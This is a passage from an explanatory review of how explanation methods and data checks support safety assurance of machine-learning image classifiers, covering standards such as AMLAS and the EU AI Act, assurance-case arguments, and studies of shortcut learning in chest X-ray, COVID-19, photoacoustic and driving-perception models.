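- **Completeness:** the images cover the conditions the model will meet. For 43 traffic signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few datasets contain them all, so developers have to identify the gaps and justify them.
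- **Accuracy:** the labels are right. Hawkins and colleagues cite a retinal model that made 30% fewer errors after three specialists settled their disagreements through adjudication instead of a majority vote.
- **Balance:** no important group is too small. They criticize a kidney-failure model whose training data came from men in 93.6% of cases.

The hypothetical hospital with the tagged X-rays could meet most of these requirements. Its images came from the scanners it used, and its two classes were the same size. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a dataset with balanced classes can still be biased in other features, but the developers would have to list the tag as a feature before they could check its balance.

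The rule on verification data is a better safeguard. It requires a team with a different mindset from the developers to collect these images, looking for realistic ways to make the model fail, and to keep them hidden from the developers. The team might include images of healthy patients with a tag and diseased patients without one.

Explanations play a minor role in AMLAS. Under AMLAS, a model's safety requirements must always cover performance and robustness, but Hawkins and colleagues describe interpretability as a "soft constraint". Interpretability can become a safety requirement only if developers link it clearly to a safety outcome.

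Following AMLAS in full is a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, built with ISO 21448 and AMLAS. The AMLAS process alone produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations specific to health care.

### Aviation and medical devices

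The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes it as EASA's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, which assist a human, and as a roadmap towards a framework for trustworthy AI. EASA separates explanations for developers and accident investigators from explanations for pilots and other users. Explanations used to debug a classifier are in the first group. The concept paper is not binding, but it shows manufacturers what EASA may ask for later.

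In the US, FDA guidance documents are recommendations, and manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) cite a framework the FDA had proposed for AI-based medical software as an example of guidance that reflects how developers build machine-learning models. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected and labeled their data, and that they keep test data independent of training data. Both could help expose a shortcut, but neither requires an explanation method.

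### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only document in the table that creates legal duties by itself, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices

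According to the regulation, the delay happened mainly because the technical standards that manufacturers need and the national supervisory bodies were both late. A diagnostic X-ray classifier that needs outside approval under medical device law falls under the 2028 date. If the manufacturer puts it on the market before then, the new duties apply only once its design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

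The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery, but the EU must take them into account when it writes the safety rules for those products. This could eventually make some of EASA's expectations binding.

Article 10 of the Act deals with data faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, high-risk systems must use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A hospital that prints no tags on its images is a different setting from one that tags half of them, so a developer who sells to both would have good reason to test in both.

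Developers must also look for and correct biases that could affect health and safety. The 2026 amendment lets them process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose if no other data will do. This can help them obtain group labels that privacy law might otherwise block. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists the remaining requirements as risk management, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The transparency rule requires that deployers, such as the hospital, be able to interpret the system's output. It does not oblige the developer to use explanations for debugging. Explanations are one way to meet the duty to find data faults, and a well-designed test on altered images may be another.

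### How explanations enter an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers draw this argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top. They split that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test report, and they record the assumptions and context each claim depends on.

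Loba and colleagues recommend separating the risk argument, which covers how the design reduces each hazard, from the confidence argument, which covers the reasons to trust the evidence. For an X-ray model, the result of a test on images with pasted tags belongs in the risk argument, while the reasons for believing that those tags resemble real ones belong in the confidence argument.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for explanations. The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and it rests on three smaller claims:

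1. **Right method.** The explanation is of the type needed and is faithful to what the model does.
2. **Right context.** The right people get it at the right time and in the right setting.
3. **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

The purpose of explanations changes over a system's life cycle. While developers are managing data, explanations should reveal weaknesses in the data, such as gaps and imbalances. During verification, they should reveal weaknesses in the model, and after release, they should help users understand individual decisions.

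Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work, but they get no explanation of either network. The design also limits shortcuts somewhat, because a printed mark on the scan can affect the diagnosis only by changing the map. The second network could still rely on a misleading pattern of tissue.

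Faithfulness is the hardest part to support for heatmaps. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match the model's outputs can mislead, because they may not capture causes, several very different explanations may match equally well, and a small change to the image can produce a different explanation.

### A worked claim about scanner marks

Suppose the invented hospital has repaired its model and wants to claim that "the classifier does not rely on scanner marks". No test can establish this as it stands, because the claim does not define the marks or how much influence counts as relying on them. The developers could narrow it to:

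"On frontal chest X-rays from scanner types A, B and C, adding or removing any of the 12 listed marks changes the model's answer in fewer than 1% of images."

The main evidence is an editing test. If the developers paste the tag onto 300 X-rays of healthy patients and no answer changes, they can work out how surprising that would be if the true rate were 1%:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a mark changed the classifier's output in 1% of images, a test of about 300 images would show no changes only about 5% of the time. Testers who see no changes in 300 images can therefore claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To claim a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 images without a change. They should test diseased patients separately and repeat the test for each mark, because an average could hide one mark that matters.

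Engineers use the term "defeater" for an objection that could overturn a claim or its evidence. The table shows the evidence the hospital might collect and the possible defeaters for it.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The list of marks is complete | Clusters of internal relevance, an audit of scanner records, two radiologists' descriptions of counterfactual images | The scanners also leave a pattern of noise that nobody can see |
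| No listed mark changes the answers | Editing tests, with a gray patch as a control | Pasted marks look different from printed ones, or two marks act only in combination |
| The test images represent the hospital's patients | Records of scanner, ward and date | The portable scanner used for the sickest patients is missing |
| The model works where the marks differ | Worst-group accuracy and an external test at a hospital without tags | The other hospital's patients are easier to diagnose, which hides a loss of accuracy |
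| The claim stays true after release | New tests after each retraining or change of scanner | A software update changes the tag without notice |

Explanations mostly support the first row by helping the developers find marks for the list, but the editing test provides the evidence that the marks don't matter. A heatmap with nothing highlighted in the corner would be weak evidence in the second row, since heatmaps can miss features that affect the whole image. The failed repair of the timestamp shortcut in a vision transformer showed that a measure of sensitivity to a concept vector has the same problem.

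Ward and Habli's three claims can help check the explanation evidence. For the counterfactual images, the developers would have to show that the edits affect the classifier for the reason the radiologists describe, for example by repeating the most important edits without the generative model. They would also show the radiologists the images before release, while repairs are still possible, and place them in side-by-side pairs to make changes in tint visible.

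The developers can test the objection about invisible noise by covering the marks and training another network to recognize the scanner. If that network can't, the objection is much weaker. If it can, the disease model might be using the same pattern, and the developers would then check by comparing the disease model's answers for similar patients on different scanners.

If an objection remains, the developers have to narrow the claim further or add protection outside the model, such as an independent reading by a radiologist. Even a successful claim about marks covers only one cause of error. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety.

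### The 2026 rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA investigated which explanation methods can provide the kind of evidence the standards demand. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, and grouped them into seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. They judged whether each method's type of output could satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

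| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

One criterion for hazard identification requires a directed path from a condition to the hazardous behavior. A structural causal model meets this criterion because it includes a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, along with equations for how strong the effects are. SHAP produces a ranked list of features, which fails the criterion even if the ranking is accurate, because it contains no directed paths.

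To compare methods at each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues gave 2 points for satisfying a criterion and 1 for partly satisfying it:

gap = (best causal method − best other method) ÷ maximum score.

The data-management stage has three criteria and a maximum score of 6. A method's output must show what the dataset lacks, show whether the dataset is complete and representative, and link each triggering condition to a data requirement. The structural causal model satisfied all three criteria and scored 6. No non-causal method fully satisfied any of them, and the best scored 3, which leaves a gap of (6 − 3)/6 = 50%. The gap was 62.5% for hazard identification and 50% for incident investigation. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that these three stages need causal methods because all three gaps exceed their 30% threshold.

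The 50% gap for data management is less secure than it looks. Changing any single score by one step would still leave a gap of 33%, but two such changes in the same direction would reduce it to 17%. Priyadershi and colleagues scored the methods themselves, and they acknowledge that two of the three data criteria depend on how they interpreted the clauses.

Priyadershi and colleagues also read "causal" strictly, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, so that evidence is causal only when it can show what would happen if someone changed a condition. An engineer might read the same clause as requiring a well-reasoned account of how the failure happened. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that other readings would favor causal methods less.

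The rubric also leaves out most of the methods developers use to search for data faults, including heatmap clustering, concept vectors and training-data attribution. SHAP failed the first data criterion because its output doesn't describe the dataset as a whole, but clusters of thousands of heatmaps do reveal patterns across a dataset. The rubric therefore doesn't show whether such methods meet the standards' data requirements.

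### What happened in the pilot

The scores are based on the type of output, so a causal model with incorrect links still gets full marks. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their pilot shows why it matters. They added seven kinds of disturbance, such as rain or blur, at several strengths to 1,996 real driving clips and measured how far an NVIDIA driving model's planned path deviated from normal.

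The researchers used software to fit a structural causal model to the results. The software draws an arrow between two variables only if a statistical test finds a clear enough connection, and a lower threshold makes the test stricter. The researchers also compared the clips before and after each disturbance.

| Disturbance | Causal model, threshold 0.01 | Causal model, threshold 0.05 | Before-and-after comparison |
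|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, darkness, noise | Found | Found | Found |
| Fog | Missed | Found | Found |
| Motion blur, rain, blocked sensor | Missed | Missed | Found |

The simple comparison found all seven effects, while the causal model found three at the stricter threshold and four at the looser threshold of 0.10. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the misses to the statistical test's low sensitivity to small effects in columns of mostly zeros. A safety engineer who relied on the fitted diagram would have concluded that rain did not affect the driving model.

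The before-and-after comparison gives causal evidence, even in Pearl's sense, so Priyadershi and colleagues seem too modest in calling it correlational. They themselves added the disturbances to the clips, which makes the comparison an experiment that measures the effect of changing a condition. Pasting a hospital tag onto an X-ray works in the same way. Both tests directly measure one link in the chain from condition to hazard, though neither produces a diagram of the whole chain.

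SHAP was also somewhat useful, ranking the actual disturbance among the top five features in 52.9% of the driving failures checked that the model's written reasons did not reflect. In one of these failures, the car was approaching a stop signal in an artificially brightened clip, and its planned path was off by 32 meters. SHAP ranked the brightness only eighth, and the causal model's learned signal pointed to a symptom instead of the cause. When the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects across the whole dataset, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer (30.8%).

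The pilot involved one driving model and three of the six methods, and Grad-CAM could not run on that model. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters score all the methods without seeing the original scores. They have committed to downgrading any verdict the raters dispute.

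## Have these methods made deployed systems safer?

A developer can find a flaw with an explanation method without making anyone safer. The repair may fail, or it may work in the laboratory but not at the hospital that buys the model. The evidence that explanations improve safety can therefore reach five levels:

1. Someone finds a flaw in the data or the model.
2. After a repair, accuracy improves on a constructed test, such as X-rays with a pasted tag.
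3. Accuracy improves on an external test, with data from a site, device or population that did not supply the training data.
4. Hazardous situations become rarer in a simulation or recording of the whole system, such as a car approaching an obstacle.
5. Harm or incidents become rarer in real use.

There is good evidence for the first two. SpRAy revealed the blue padding around aeroplanes, and dermatologists found that a skin cancer app was reacting to skin texture. In constructed tests, RR-ClArC nearly eliminated the timestamp shortcut in one network but failed in another. The evidence for the other three is much weaker. Two well-known investigations of chest X-ray models show what explanations can add to an external test.

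### Pneumonia and the hospital's identity

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on new patients from all three sources.

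| What ranked the patients | Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Network | Indiana (external) | 0.815 |
| Hospital's pneumonia rate, no image | Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.861 |

About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, would score 0.861 on the combined test. The network could exploit the same difference, which is why it scored higher on the combined test (0.931) than at either hospital alone. Its score in Indiana was no worse than its scores within the two training hospitals, so the external test mainly showed that the combined score was inflated. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score there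 has a wide margin of error (0.745 to 0.885).

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues trained more networks on 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 internally but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

Heatmaps played a smaller part in this study than many retellings suggest. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The heatmaps that highlighted metal tokens in the corners came from that network, not from the pneumonia detector. They also showed that removing the tokens wouldn't have solved the problem, because an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital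 with at least 95% certainty.

The researchers found another difference by looking through the images. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the wards did, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Even a model built for a single hospital could therefore learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

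### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models and tested them on images from other hospitals.

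Their first dataset had 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in publications and from websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the NIH. The second seemed safer because both its sources were in the same region of Spain. The 2020 preprint by DeGrave and colleagues gives these AUROCs:

| Training data | Internal test | External test (the other dataset) |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
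| Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The University of Washington's computer science school, where the researchers worked, reported that accuracy fell by half (Allen School, 2021). More precisely, the first model's advantage over chance fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26. The Spanish model's advantage fell by 60%, so collecting images in one region had not prevented the problem.

Other causes could produce the same drop, and DeGrave and colleagues tested two of them. Simpler networks did no better on the external images. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

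### What the explanations added

The external test had already shown that these models were unreliable, but not which image features they relied on. Heatmaps suggested that these included left/right markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to make images of uninfected patients look like those of COVID-19 patients, and vice versa. These networks changed the markers and borders, but also the lungs, so the data did contain some real signs of disease for a model to learn.

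The researchers then edited images to test whether the suspected features affected the predictions. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the left/right markers raised the uninfected patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about 0.0001% to 50%. The infected patient's fell only from 99.99% to 98.7%, so that model must also have used other evidence. Both changes were larger than nearly all those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving another uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%, which would not have changed the diagnosis.

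The audit also raised the problem that an external test can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even in images from new hospitals, networks could recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining external performance came from such shortcuts.

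Zech and colleagues point out that the chest-drain shortcut is a clearer example. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a model that relies on them may pass an ordinary external test, but a heatmap could reveal the problem.

### Do repaired models work better elsewhere?

Neither investigation used its heatmaps to repair a model and then test it at another hospital. Two other studies come closer by training models to ignore irrelevant parts of an image and testing them on data where the shortcut no longer worked.

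Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected that models with better heatmaps would also work better on new data. They compared several training methods that use an expert's outline of the relevant area. Some, including RRR, penalize gradients outside the outline. Another, called ActDiff, scrambles the pixels outside it and penalizes the network if its internal activations change:

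penalty = ‖activations(original) − activations(scrambled)‖.

The first experiment used artificial images with one or two crosses, in which the position of a small box also revealed the class. In the test images, the box was in the opposite position. An ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUROC of 0. A network trained only on images with a scrambled background learned to use the crosses and did well on the test. Its heatmaps still highlighted the box, so a developer who trusted them would have rejected a sound model.

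The researchers then built tests from real medical images in which the disease was correlated with the hospital or the direction of the X-ray, and they made this correlation different in the training and test images. The training methods improved accuracy, but the models whose heatmaps best matched the experts' outlines were not consistently the most accurate. Because the researchers constructed the shift themselves, these tests are weaker evidence than a test at a new hospital would be.

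*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) provides the strongest evidence of an improvement on external data. Its method, ISNet, computes an LRP heatmap for each training image and penalizes relevance outside the lungs. After training, the model no longer needs heatmaps or lung outlines.

The researchers first added shapes to the background of COVID-19 X-rays, with a different shape for each class. The table shows the F1 score averaged over the classes. This score combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect model would score 1.

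| Model | Same shapes as in training | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| RRR | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Lungs cut out before classification | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
| ISNet | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Isolating the lungs in each image before classifying it, which doesn't use explanations, also stopped the shapes from having any effect. But ISNet was more accurate and doesn't need a second network to find the lungs in each new patient's image.

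Bassi and colleagues also trained models to detect COVID-19 and tuberculosis using images without artificial shapes, then tested them on images from outside sources. ISNet did significantly better than every other model they tried. This supports using heatmaps during training, but it doesn't show that inspecting heatmaps leads to successful repairs. The developers had decided in advance that everything outside the lungs was irrelevant. ISNet could still rely on shortcuts inside the lungs, such as a chest drain, and the team that developed it also ran the tests.

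### Models that recognized the machine

In October 2026, Yesil reported in *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* that models could appear to diagnose disease by recognizing which machine had made an image. The report is based on *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a June 2026 paper by Bender, Knopp and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed CFKD. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into the body and records the sound waves that the tissue produces as it absorbs the light.

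The researchers compared four machines of the same model and found that they differed in noise, laser energy and sensor wear. Two of the machines had supplied images of 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. Even after a five-step correction of the images, a network always identified which machine had made them. It did nearly as well (AUROC 0.98) with patches of only 3 by 3 millimeters.

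To test whether a disease model would use this information, the researchers selected training images so that disease and machine were correlated to different degrees. They measured this with the phi coefficient, φ. If each machine supplies half of the images and half of all patients are ill, φ is the difference between the machines' shares of ill patients:

φ = share ill on machine 1 − share ill on machine 2.

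With a 75/25 split between the two machines, φ is 0.5 or −0.5. A model trained with that imbalance did well on test images with the same imbalance, but got steadily worse as the imbalance in the test images weakened and reversed. There were signs of bias even at a φ of 0.25, where the split would be 62.5/37.5. A model trained without any correlation was stable on every test set and showed no significant difference between machines.

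Grad-CAM maps agreed with these results. Without a correlation, the maps highlighted the middle of the tissue. As the correlation grew, they increasingly highlighted noisy areas, including the region above the skin, where there could be no disease. But the researchers didn't need the maps for the repair, only a record of which machine had made each image, so that they could balance the training data.

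Yesil writes that accuracy gained this way "inevitably" collapses when other clinics use the classifier. The researchers didn't test this, since all the patients came from one hospital and they created the imbalance themselves; in the original data, about half the people examined on each machine were ill. The two machines were different versions of the same model, and two identical ones might be harder to tell apart. The repair worked on this constructed test, but the researchers didn't try it on external data.

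### Hazardous situations on the road

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) evaluated more than accuracy by counting the errors that could lead to a collision. They built a monitor that warns when a car's object detector is likely to miss something. Its explanations describe operating conditions, such as weather, time of day, brightness and blur, rather than which pixels the detector used.

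The monitor learns typical sets of conditions, called prototypes, and a rule for whether the detector is reliable near each one. It is "fuzzy" because a situation can belong to a group to some degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + distance² / σ²),

where distance is how far the current conditions are from the prototype and σ measures how spread out the group is. At a distance of σ the membership is 0.5, and at twice that distance it is 0.2.

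Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 recorded street images and tested it on another 2,626. It found ten groups of conditions and linked two of them to missed objects. One of those two was clear nights on city streets with low brightness and contrast. Engineers can turn this finding into a readable rule that forbids automated driving in such conditions, which is harder to do with a heatmap.

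For the safety test, the researchers kept the 87% of test images that were within the permitted conditions. They counted a miss as hazardous if the missed object was a stopped car in the area ahead. The table shows their results converted to rates per 10,000 images.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses left | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Naive Bayes | 22 | 35 | 3,906 |
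| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 | 50 | 320 |

The fuzzy monitor was the only one that caught none of the hazardous misses. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that it increased safety more than the alternatives did. The fuzzy monitor's advantage was that it rarely interrupted the driving function. The neural network caught about 85% of the hazards but gave needless warnings in 77% of images. Random warnings at that rate would catch about 77% of the hazards.

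These numbers are also less reliable than they look. The test had only about 2,300 images, so the rates correspond to roughly 9 to 13 hazardous misses. Caught and remaining misses should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 38 to 57, so the monitors may not have been tested on the same images.

The researchers also used the groups to calculate an upper limit on the collision rate for an assurance case. They assumed a stopped car every 500 meters, a 23% chance of missing it, and a crash after every miss. At 40 kilometers per hour, that gives a crash about every three minutes. The real rate should be far lower, because the system can use earlier images to keep track of a car, and the researchers calculated that a crash takes 14 misses in a row. But a car that is hard to see in one image is usually hard to see in the next, so the misses can't safely be treated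 as independent. A simulation in which the car brakes and its view changes could give a more realistic figure.

### Evidence from real use

None of the studies described here measured whether explanations reduced injuries, missed diagnoses or recalls in a deployed system. Even the COVID-19 audit may have prevented little direct harm. At least one flawed model, COVID-Net, had been installed in several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave told the Allen School that it was safe to assume clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

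Researchers can test image classifiers in working hospitals. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* describes a real-time evaluation of a COVID-19 model across 12 US hospitals, which followed earlier tests on X-rays from other institutions. But the main outcomes measured the model's performance, not what happened to patients.

Measuring a reduction in harm requires many patients. Suppose a hospital misses 2% of collapsed lungs and a repaired model could reduce this to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 2,300 patients with collapsed lungs in each group. If one X-ray in 100 shows the condition, each group would need about 230,000 X-rays.

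Such a trial would show whether the repaired model was safer, but not whether the explanations had made it safer. To test that, some development teams would have to work with explanations and others without them, with the same data and time. Incident reports can't easily answer the question, because a flaw that developers repair before release never causes an incident. Manufacturers could help by publishing how they found each flaw, what they changed and how the new version performed in use.

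### What works without explanations

Several of the flaws in this section could be found or avoided without a heatmap. External testing exposed the flaws in the COVID-19 models, and keeping the pneumonia rate equal at both hospitals removed the inflation in the internal score. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing the network's architecture had limited impact, but working with the data and collecting better data had "a very sizable impact". He and DeGrave recommend that each hospital in a study supply images of both infected and uninfected patients.

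Developers can also test a dataset for specific shortcuts. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained classifiers to detect one image property each, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without it, a disease model could use the same property. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This check would miss any property that nobody had trained a classifier to detect.

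Testing a model again on later data can reveal a problem even within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUROC was 0.76 on its original dataset but 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution that extended almost a year further. Monitoring can detect a drop like this even if nobody knows the cause, but it needs correct diagnoses for comparison, and patients may already have been affected by then.

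These methods need data that developers may not have. A small company may not be able to get X-rays from a second hospital, and balancing the data across machines requires a record of which machine made each image. Explanations can help developers who lack this data decide what to look for, but they are a poor substitute for the other tests because a developer can easily misread an explanation as proof that a model is sound.

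### False reassurance

Janizek told the Allen School that a COVID-19 model might seem to behave well to someone who looked at only a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only across many images. Some of the heatmaps did highlight the lungs, so a developer who saw those first might have stopped checking.

Heatmaps are useful as an additional check, but they could do harm if developers skip the external test because the heatmaps look clean. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 100 models rely on a dangerous shortcut, and that a heatmap review catches 60% of these while an external test catches 90%. If developers use only the heatmap review, 12 faulty models reach patients. If they use only the external test, three do. If they use both, about one does, assuming the two checks' misses are independent.

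External tests and heatmaps won't be independent checks. Both could miss a slight change in brightness that is common to the two hospitals. Combining them is still more valuable than using either alone, because a heatmap could reveal a chest-drain shortcut that an external test misses.

Explanations can also give false reassurance after release. In the University of Michigan trial, clinicians who used a biased model did not perform significantly better when they also saw explanations. A hospital that relies on explanations to help doctors catch the model's mistakes may drop a safeguard that works, such as having a radiologist read the X-ray before seeing the model's answer.
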